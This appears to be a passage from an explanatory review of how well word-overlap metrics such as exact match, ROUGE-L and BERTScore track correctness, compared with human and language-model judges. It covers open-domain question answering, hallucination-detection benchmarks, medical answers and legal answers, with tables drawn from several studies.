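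Exact match underrates language models much more, because they write their own sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, hand-graded 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. In open-domain question answering, the system is not given a passage that contains the answer. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and returned a short answer. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT answering from memory, with and without example answers in its prompt.

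| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Marked by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR (lowest search-based system) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² (highest search-based system) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT came last by a wide margin on exact match. It ranked first under hand marking when given examples, and was within two points of the best search-based systems without them. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its hand-marked accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from writing answers in the expected form.

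Across the 12 systems, Kendall's $\tau$ with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. The two InstructGPT entries cause most of this disagreement. Without them, $\tau$ computed from the published scores is about 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for token F1. Token F1 therefore worked well for ranking systems that all wrote short answers.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected by the reason for the mismatch. Half restated the reference in other words, and a fifth answered questions with several valid answers. Another 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" when the reference was "July 4, 1960". In the remaining 14% or so, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong, and no method of comparing an answer with a reference can fix those problems.

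A simple way to score long answers is to check whether they contain the reference answer. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* on answers from four language-model systems, including GPT-3.5 and Bing Chat, which they also marked by hand. The check agreed with hand marking on 80 to 85% of answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and on 90 to 92% of answers to 1,938 trivia questions from TriviaQA. It understated accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points on the first set and 7 to 8 on the second. Because the gap was similar for all four systems, they ranked in the same order as under hand marking on each set.

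BERTScore did worse here too. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if its BERTScore was above 0.5. For seven of the ten combinations of system and dataset (one system was search-based), this rule agreed with people less often than marking every answer right would have. They chose 0.5 as the most natural value and didn't tune it, so a different pass mark might have worked better.

### ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3

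Research on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, relies heavily on overlap scores. A detector estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong without seeing a reference answer. To test a detector, researchers need thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and many get the labels from ROUGE-L. They count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is above 0.3.

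Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this rule to test a detector called semantic entropy. It has the model answer the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$, then

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c).$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the meaning.

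Kuhn and colleagues checked the 0.3 rule's labels by hand on 200 answers from each of two datasets. The labels were right for 96% of the answers on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. On TriviaQA, the model's measured accuracy fell from 50.6% with a pass mark of 0.3 to 45.6% with 0.5 and 39.4% with exact match, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. On CoQA, where answers vary more, the AUROC fell from 0.77 with the 0.3 rule to 0.67 with exact match.

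These checks support the rule under the conditions in which Kuhn and colleagues used it. TriviaQA's references are mostly single words or very short phrases, and the prompt contained ten examples of equally short answers. Later work moved to chat models and longer answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked models for one brief but complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters, or roughly 16 words. Because of the length ceiling, a 16-word answer can score at most 0.22 against a two-word reference, so the 0.3 rule would mark it wrong even if it were correct.

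*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of the mistakes that follow. The scores below come from the ROUGE-L formula.

| Question | Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | wrong |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong |
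| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | right |

All three labels are mistaken. Errors of the first kind, where the answer is right but longer than the reference, were the most common.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that the best pass mark varied between tasks and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. Some of the papers they cite use 0.5 for ROUGE-L, while others try a range from 0.1 to 1.0.

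### Checking the labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the 0.3 rule on answers from two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with SQuAD's passages removed. A language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as wrong.

Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Wrong answers are the study's positive class, so precision is the share of answers flagged as wrong that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were flagged. Agreement appears to be measured with Cohen's kappa.

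| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The figures are consistent with a sample of 70 wrong and 130 right answers. If that was the sample, the ROUGE rule marked 67 of the wrong answers as wrong, but it also marked 100 of the right answers as wrong. The judge also marked 67 of the wrong answers as wrong, along with 24 of the right ones.

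The researchers deliberately picked the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so that they could study how ROUGE fails. The counts above imply between 76 and 130 such disagreements. The sample shows that people usually side with the judge when the two conflict, but it isn't representative of ordinary answers, so it can't show how often ROUGE is wrong overall.

ROUGE does better in a wider comparison in the same study, which measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones on all three datasets, using the judge's labels as the truth. With no example answers in the prompt, ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, compared with 0.769 and 0.730 for BERTScore and 0.624 and 0.682 for BLEU.

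BERTScore performed worse than plain word matching in three separate studies of short answers. This is probably because whether an answer is correct often depends on one name or number, and BERTScore gives partial credit for a similar one.

AUROC doesn't depend on a pass mark, which explains how ROUGE can do well on it while the 0.3 rule does badly. Right answers do tend to score higher than wrong ones, but for a wordy model many of both fall below 0.3. The accuracy figures from the two kinds of label show how much this matters:

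| Dataset | Model | ROUGE rule, no examples (%) | Judge, no examples (%) | ROUGE rule, five examples (%) | Judge, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8 | 39.0 | 20.9 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

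Without examples in the prompt, the judge rates the two models as equally good on SQuAD, while Llama scores more than 14 points higher under the ROUGE rule. Both prompts asked for answers as brief as possible, but the models often gave longer ones.

With five example answers in the prompt, the models write answers that look more like the references, which brings the ROUGE rule's labels closer to the judge's. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the gap shrinks from 36 points to 16, as accuracy rises by 25 points under the ROUGE rule but only 5 under the judge's labels. Exact match similarly exaggerated InstructGPT's gain from examples.

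The ROUGE rule can still rank models in the wrong order when its accuracy figures are closer to the judge's. With examples, the judge puts Mistral ahead of Llama by 7 points on NQ-Open and 4 on SQuAD, while the ROUGE rule puts Llama ahead by 7 and 6. The judge can also make mistakes, but in the human-labelled sample it rejected far more right answers than it accepted wrong ones, so leniency is unlikely to explain why its accuracy figures are mostly higher.

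### When the detector and the label both depend on length

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that hallucination detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance when the judge's labels replace ROUGE's. That figure is for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This drop of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, and the 45.9% comes from dividing by the final value instead. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

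That is the most extreme of 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset. AUROC fell in 28 of them and rose in eight. Averaged over the three datasets, without example answers, the results were:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
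| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty over several sampled answers, corrected for their length. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal vectors. Eigenscore measures how consistent these vectors are across several answers, while eRank and LogDet measure how spread out they are within one answer.

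With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer beats all six detectors on both models. This happens because the 0.3 rule marks long answers wrong, so a detector that flags long answers agrees with it. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy does best on both models. Length still does better than chance because wrong answers tend to be longer, but it loses most of its apparent success. Eigenscore and eRank, whose scores correlate with length at 0.76 to 0.89, also lose much of theirs.

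Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors in the labels pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any detector. They also prove that if the errors and a detector's scores both depend on the same thing, such as length, the AUROC is biased, and more data won't correct it. In their experiments on four datasets, with four models and eight detectors, length did well as a detector when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but ranked last when judges did the labelling.

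*The Illusion of Progress* isolates the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, and measuring AUROC against ROUGE labels again. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.843 to 0.919 after four. The study doesn't name the detector, but the starting values match those of perplexity. Under the ROUGE-L formula, an exact copy of the reference scores only 0.33 after four repetitions, so few answers other than near-perfect matches can still pass.

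Example answers also reduce this problem. With them, the average gap between the AUROCs under the two kinds of label narrowed in eight of the ten pairings of five detectors with two models. The loss, this time measured as a share of the ROUGE value, shrank from 16.7% to 4.2% for eRank on Llama but grew from 6.8% to 12.5% for length-normalised entropy on Mistral.

Researchers who can't afford a language-model judge can use ROUGE-L recall with a pass mark of 1 instead of the 0.3 rule. This accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers and compared the marks with seven kinds of automatic label. Language-model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human marks, and ROUGE-L recall with a pass mark of 1 came next. Like any recall score, it doesn't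 penalise long or hedged answers.

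## Do overlap scores agree with doctors' judgements?

Someone who sends a doctor a photo of a swollen wound needs a likely diagnosis, a treatment and advice on how urgently to be seen. Several teams have compared overlap scores with experts' ratings of such open-ended answers to patients' questions. ROUGE usually agrees with the experts only weakly, and BERTScore agrees somewhat better. Language-model judges agree with the experts more closely than either score in most comparisons, but the gap is smaller than the papers' summaries suggest.

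### Ratings by practising doctors

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, assembled 16,041 expert judgements of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. Most questions come with several reference answers by medical professionals. There are three English test sets:

- DermaVQA has 100 questions about skin problems, with photos. Two practising dermatologists rated the answers.
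- WoundcareVQA has 93 questions about wounds, also with photos. Two practising doctors, specialists in surgery and emergency medicine, rated the answers.
- LiveQA has 40 health questions that people sent to the US National Institutes of Health. The answers and ratings come from a 2017 competition, so the systems are much older.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered the skin and wound questions, and the doctors rated the overall quality of each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The doctors could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them.

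Yim and colleagues then computed item-level correlations between these ratings and several metrics. The table gives the mean of Pearson's $r$, Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of text, and Prometheus is a small open model trained to grade responses. BERTScore and BLEURT use whichever reference gives the highest score.

| Metric | Skin | Consumer health (LiveQA) | Wounds |
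|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Prometheus | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-L agrees poorly with doctors' judgements on all three sets, and BERTScore agrees better on each. For short factual answers, however, plain word matching did better than BERTScore. A likely reason for the difference is that medical advice can be paraphrased in many more ways than a name or a date.

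The published abstract of *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, LREC 2026) still states that language-model judges "significantly outperform traditional metrics". That fits the results on the wound questions, where the three large judges are far ahead. On LiveQA, however, BERTScore beats two of them and trails Gemini by only 0.02. That gap means very little, because the sampling error of a correlation this size is about 0.05 with 233 answers. On Spearman's $\rho$ alone, BERTScore is slightly ahead of Gemini, at 0.48 to 0.46.

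Two of the judges had written many of the skin and wound answers, so they may have favoured their own. DeepSeek-V3, the third judge, wrote none of the answers, yet it did about as well as the other two on wounds and only slightly worse on skin. Self-preference therefore can't explain most of the judges' lead on the wound questions.

GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with doctors less when they had no reference answers. Yim and colleagues reran both judges on the skin and wound questions, giving them only the question, the photos and the answer to be scored. GPT-4o's average correlation with the doctors fell from 0.38 to 0.18 on skin and from 0.38 to 0.24 on wounds. Gemini's fell from 0.41 to 0.14 on skin and from 0.37 to 0.19 on wounds. Without references, both judges agreed with the dermatologists less than BERTScore did on skin questions. These models are from 2024, and current ones probably know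 more medicine, but the result shows how much a judge can depend on an expert's answer.

### How a rule about ties distorts the comparison

Yim and colleagues also report a pairwise test, in which BERTScore does much worse. For two systems' answers to the same question, they checked whether the metric and the human rater gave the same result (win, loss or tie). On LiveQA, Gemini matched the raters on 64% of pairs and BERTScore on only 29%, although their correlations with the raters' scores were almost the same.

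The likely cause is how the test defines a tie. Human raters and judges use scales with a few steps, so they often give two answers the same rating. BERTScore almost never gives two answers the same score, so Yim and colleagues counted any difference below 0.05 as a tie. They applied this cutoff to all numerical metrics, regardless of their spread. BERTScore's range is so narrow that 0.05 is a large difference. With the default English model, it can exceed the gap between the scores of a good answer and an unrelated one. For a metric with widely spread scores, the same cutoff would produce too few ties.

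Prometheus's results show how much the scale matters. Its correlation with the LiveQA ratings was 0.26, well below BERTScore's 0.41, yet it agreed with the raters on 61% of pairs. A fairer test would use the validation questions to choose a separate cutoff for each metric, or leave out pairs that the raters scored equally. Until someone runs such a test, the correlations are the better evidence.

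Kendall's $\tau$ isn't perfectly neutral either. In its usual form, it penalises a metric that never ties when the raters often do. If the answers were split equally among ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, a metric that ordered the three groups correctly but had no ties would reach a $\tau$ of only about 0.82, while a judge that used the same three ratings could reach 1.

### The Chinese results

The three Chinese sets are MedDialog, which contains questions to doctors on a consultation website, and Chinese versions of the skin and wound questions. The overlap scores did better on two of the three.

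| Metric | Skin | Online consultations (MedDialog) | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

BERTScore agrees with doctors as well as the judges do on skin questions, and better than they do on consultations. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared pairs of adjacent tokens, agrees with doctors as well as GPT-4o does on both. It does far better than ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, probably because the software treats each Chinese character as a separate token. Many Chinese words have two characters, so ROUGE-2 comes close to counting shared words, while ROUGE-1 counts single characters that occur in many unrelated words.

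Yim and colleagues suggest that overlap scores did well here because the answers were shorter. The rating task was different too. The Chinese answers had a single rater, who had trained at a Chinese medical school but had done no residency and wasn't practising. This rater checked whether an answer was factually consistent with the references, whereas the doctors who rated the English answers could use their own judgement. Resemblance to a reference should predict consistency with it better than it predicts medical quality. But neither explanation accounts for the wound questions, which had the same kind of rating and on which BERTScore reached only 0.12.

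### Doctors' own answers as a test

Another way to test a metric is to score answers that doctors are known to accept. For the wound questions, Yim and colleagues scored one of the three reference answers against the other two, as if a model had written it. They then scored GPT-4o's answers against all three.

| Score | Doctor's answer, English | GPT-4o's answer, English | Doctor's answer, Chinese | GPT-4o's answer, Chinese |
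|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

The human experts preferred the doctors' answers in both languages, but GPT-4o ranked first on all four automatic scores. Testing more questions won't remove this bias.

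GPT-4o had some advantages. Its answers had an extra reference to match, and it judged itself in the last automatic comparison. The human scores aren't fully comparable either, since the figure for doctors is the share of their colleagues' answers that they found acceptable. The extra reference could explain the small English differences in ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but it's unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's ROUGE-L in Chinese is more than double the doctors'.

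Even excellent doctors score well below 1 on these metrics. A doctor's English answer gets a ROUGE-L of 0.44 and a BERTScore of 0.66, though colleagues accept nearly all such answers. A model with a ROUGE-L of 0.45 on this benchmark therefore matches doctors' wording about as closely as doctors match each other's, and a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better advice.

### A panel of judges against clinicians

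MedHELM (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of medical benchmarks from Stanford that scores answers to its open-ended tasks with a jury of three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rates accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. To check the jury, the researchers had clinicians rate 56 answers on the same criteria. The answers were 31 clinical notes based on conversations between doctors and patients (ACI-Bench) and 25 replies to patients' questions (MEDIQA).

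The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. They first put each rater's scores on a common scale, so that a strict clinician and a lenient one could still agree. They then computed

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{answers}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{answers}}},$$

where $MS_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much the scores vary between answers and $MS_{\text{error}}$ how much the two raters still disagree. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

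| Compared with clinicians | All 56 answers | Clinical notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0 to 0.63) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.67) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Jury of three models | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Another clinician | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Bedi and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that the jury mirrors clinicians' judgement better than the standard metrics. The jury's agreement with clinicians is 0.03 higher than BERTScore's, and both confidence intervals are about 0.6 wide. When the answers are split by task, ROUGE-L agrees best with clinicians on clinical notes, and BERTScore agrees best on patients' questions. The jury comes second of the three on both tasks and leads only in the combined figures.

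They also point out that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, but BERTScore does too by the same test. The comparison is uneven because the jury and the metrics are compared with the average rating of at least two clinicians, while the clinicians are compared with one another in pairs. Averaging reduces the noise from any one clinician, which makes the average easier to agree with.

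These ICCs are on a different scale from the correlations in MORQA, which makes them look higher. If two raters' scores have the same spread and a Pearson correlation of $r$, this ICC equals $2r/(1+r)$. An ICC of 0.47 then corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.31, BERTScore's 0.44 to about 0.28, and ROUGE-L's 0.36 to about 0.22. These values are close to what Yim and colleagues found in English.

The version in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports the same overall ICCs and gives the number of clinicians as 20. It adds an analysis of single answers, in which the jury did substantially better than the automatic metrics in 32 to 34% of cases and the metrics did better in 27 to 29%. The jury's advantage over ROUGE-L was clearest for answers rated 3 to 4 out of 5, where it did better 62.5% of the time. The paper describes the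 strengths of the two approaches as complementary, which is a fairer summary than the preprint's. The team acknowledges there that it checked the jury on only two of its benchmarks.

### An earlier test on biomedical questions

The first language-model judges agreed with human ratings no better than overlap scores did. BioASQ is an annual competition in answering biomedical questions, and its human judges rate each multi-sentence answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These are recall (how much of the reference's information the answer contains), precision (how much of the answer's information is in the reference), repetition and readability. *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* (Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with automatic scores for answers from 2021 and 2022. The scores included SciBERTScore, which is BERTScore with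 vectors from a model trained on scientific papers.

| Metric | Precision | Recall | Readability | Precision and recall combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| SciBERTScore precision | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| SciBERTScore F1 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on ratings | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
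| GPT-4 combining other scores | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The figures are Spearman correlations, averaged over batches of about 100 answers. GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt did no better than SciBERTScore. Asking it to explain its ratings, or showing it six examples, didn't improve the combined score. GPT-3.5 beat SciBERTScore only after fine-tuning on human ratings from the 2020 competition. GPT-4 reached a similar level, but the researchers had given it the fine-tuned model's ratings, so its result isn't independent.

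The overlap scores agreed best with the ratings for precision, which BioASQ defines in much the same way as overlap scores are calculated, and much less with those for readability. None of the four criteria directly measures whether the answer is true. Hijazi and colleagues could only get ratings for their own entries and used one system per batch, so the correlations compare one system's answers across different questions. In Gao and colleagues' datasets, the same kind of comparison gave correlations near zero, but the BioASQ figures show that overlap scores can do better when the questions have definite answers.

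### Open-ended scores and multiple-choice accuracy

Many medical benchmarks report both multiple-choice accuracy and an overlap score. If both measured medical knowledge, models with higher accuracy should usually have higher overlap scores too. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues, 2025) tested this on up to 12 open models, using nine datasets scored by accuracy and nine open-ended datasets scored with eleven metrics.

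They also built a benchmark, CareQA, from the exams that Spain uses to select healthcare graduates for specialist training. It has 5,621 multiple-choice questions in medicine, nursing, biology, chemistry, psychology and pharmacology. A language model rewrote suitable ones as open-ended questions, and the team removed those with several valid answers, which left 2,769. Three reviewers unanimously accepted 73.6% of the rewritten questions they checked, so a fair number of the open-ended questions probably have flaws.

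Nearly all the open-ended metrics correlated very weakly with multiple-choice accuracy. The exception was perplexity, which here measures how well a model predicts the reference text, but its correlation was still slight. Among the open-ended tasks, only writing clinical notes had a positive correlation, which was also weak, and summarisation had a negative one.

One explanation is that the metrics are poor. The open-ended questions include CareQA's rewritten exam questions, which test the same facts as the originals, so a model that knows more should do better on both versions. If its ROUGE score isn't higher, ROUGE may not reflect that difference in knowledge.

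The other explanation is that the tasks need different abilities. A model can summarise a report without much medical knowledge, because the facts are in the report. The best evidence for this is that Arias-Duart and colleagues also used accuracy to score tasks such as classifying medical texts, and scores on most of these tasks correlated negatively with multiple-choice accuracy. Poor text metrics can't explain that, because these tasks don't use overlap scores. Scores from Prometheus, the only judge model in the study, didn't correlate with multiple-choice accuracy either.

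Both explanations are probably partly right, and the study can't separate them. With only twelve models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The team also left out the models' chat templates, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. They had found that the templates raised open-ended scores and lowered multiple-choice ones, so this choice may also have weakened the correlation. In a cleaner test, doctors would mark the answers to the open-ended CareQA questions, and researchers would compare those marks with each model's accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions.

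The scores formed three groups whose members rose and fell together: the perplexity measures, the judge on its own, and all the word-overlap and vector-based scores. ROUGE and BERTScore were both in the third group, so when both favour a model, the second score adds little independent evidence.

### Is it good for a score to stay the same after rephrasing?

Arias-Duart and colleagues also had a language model rephrase the answers six times and scored them again. ROUGE and BLEU scores changed little. Scores from Prometheus, the judge model, changed most, followed by BLEURT and BERTScore. This seems backwards, since BERTScore is meant to recognise the same meaning in different words. The researchers suggest that ROUGE and BLEU stayed stable because rephrasing keeps key medical terms, such as drug names. They attribute Prometheus's instability to its sensitivity to punctuation and formatting.

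A good metric should give the same score to two answers with the same meaning, and the judge's sensitivity to formatting is a real fault. But a metric can give consistent scores that are wrong. In the warfarin example, the right answer, "Withhold the anticoagulant from day minus five", has a ROUGE-L of 0.15. Rephrased as "Hold the blood thinner from day minus five", it gets 0.14. The score barely changes because both versions share only the same single word with the reference.

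Rewording the wrong answer, by contrast, lowers its ROUGE-L score from 0.83 ("Stop warfarin two days before surgery") to 0.46 ("Discontinue warfarin two days prior to surgery"). ROUGE-L is sensitive to wording only when an answer closely follows the reference. Most language models' answers to medical questions don't, so much of ROUGE's apparent resilience may come from scores that are already too low to fall much further.

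The same caution applies to the study's test of score stability, in which the researchers sampled 11 answers to each open-ended CareQA question and measured how much the scores varied. BLEU and ROUGE-2 varied least among the overlap scores, but they also require shared runs of words and are often close to zero for free-form answers. To show that stability is useful, a study would have to compare it with how much the same score changes when an answer becomes wrong.

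### A wrong gene and a narrow reference

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) illustrates these problems with single answers. In the revised study, four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano each answered 50 questions from each of two health datasets, ten times per question. None of the 5,000 answers matched its reference exactly. An open model with 20 billion parameters scored each answer against its reference from 0 to 1.

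On MedQuAD, whose references come from US government health pages, Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher ROUGE-L than GPT-4.1-nano, 0.172 against 0.165, but the judge scored GPT-4.1-nano much higher, 0.733 against 0.565. BERTScore was between 0.84 and 0.85 for all five models, so it barely separated them.

One MedQuAD question asks which genes cause hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a disease in which benign bone tumours grow. The reference answer names EXT1 and EXT2. GPT-4.1-nano named both, and the judge gave it an average of 0.92. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model trained on medical text, named a different gene, GNAS, and averaged 0.00. Yet MedGemma scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L (0.16 to 0.15) and token F1 (0.27 to 0.25) because it shared more of the reference's general wording. These differences are so small that the two answers effectively tie on overlap, even though only one names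 the right genes.

Buskila also had the judge score a sample of answers five times to check its consistency. Test-retest reliability was 0.94 on MedQuAD, which means that nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between the answers rather than chance. On MedicationQA it was 0.69. The gene question comes from MedQuAD, and anyone can check its answer against the reference, so there is little reason to doubt the judge on that question.

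Reliability only shows that a judge is consistent, and no clinician checked whether its scores were right. One MedicationQA question is whether alprazolam, an anxiety drug, can lower blood pressure. According to the reference answer, it works as well as captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in emergency patients with very high readings. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and averaged 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano cautioned that doctors don't usually recommend alprazolam for high blood pressure and averaged 0.04. Its answer was less direct, but many doctors would consider the warning more useful to a patient than a plain yes. Buskila attributes the low score to the narrow reference, and running the judge more often wouldn't correct it.

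## Do overlap scores track correctness in law, science and business?

Overlap scores might seem better suited to law than to medicine, because a statute often determines the wording of the right answer and paraphrasing it risks changing the legal meaning. Formulas similarly constrain answers in physics and astronomy, but a plan for entering a new market has no prescribed wording.

Researchers have tested overlap scores in law, science and business in different ways. Some studies correlated the scores with people's ratings of individual answers. Others compared each model's average scores, and most of these used a language model to judge correctness.

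### Single answers

Agreement is highest on questions about statutes. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 226 questions on Korean law. GPT-4o drafted them from the statutes, and law graduates and students corrected them. In one question, a man forges an official certificate and sells it to another man, who uses it to apply for a job. The reference answer gives each man's maximum penalty, ten years in prison, and the article of the Criminal Act that sets it. Reference answers average 30 words.

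Two groups of in-house annotators rated models' answers from 1 to 10, and the team correlated several metrics with the average rating. GPT-4o, which served as the judge, received the reference answer and the relevant provisions.

| Metric | Pearson's $r$ with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.85 |
| Token F1 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 |

Token F1 tracked annotators' ratings far better here than any overlap score tracked doctors' ratings. The rating task helped, because annotators checked whether an answer applied the supplied provisions correctly and completely, and the reference answers largely restate those provisions. Lee and colleagues don't report how many answers the annotators rated, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown.

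ROUGE-L did only half as well as token F1, which is odd because both count shared words and ROUGE-L only adds a condition about their order. Korean word order is fairly free, so that condition can lower the score of a correct answer that orders its words differently from the reference. The software may also have contributed, because a widely used ROUGE package by default deletes everything except digits and unaccented Latin letters before it compares two texts. With that setting, little would remain of a Korean answer except the digits in its article numbers and prison terms.

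Agreement is much lower for longer legal texts. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated at 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and at 0.07 with BERTScore. On SLDS, a Swiss benchmark, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.26 for headnotes, which summarise the legal point of a court decision. A language-model judge that compared each headnote with a reference also reached only 0.26, so the weak result isn't limited to overlap scores.

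Legal answers are hard to score partly because a case can have several correct solutions. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently. A reference answer usually follows one line of argument, and Nagl objects that candidates who take another get lower similarity scores. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any metric can match their judgments.

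Another legal study, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), compared BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore with legal experts' scores. But it ran all three without reference answers, so it doesn't test whether similarity to a reference tracks correctness.

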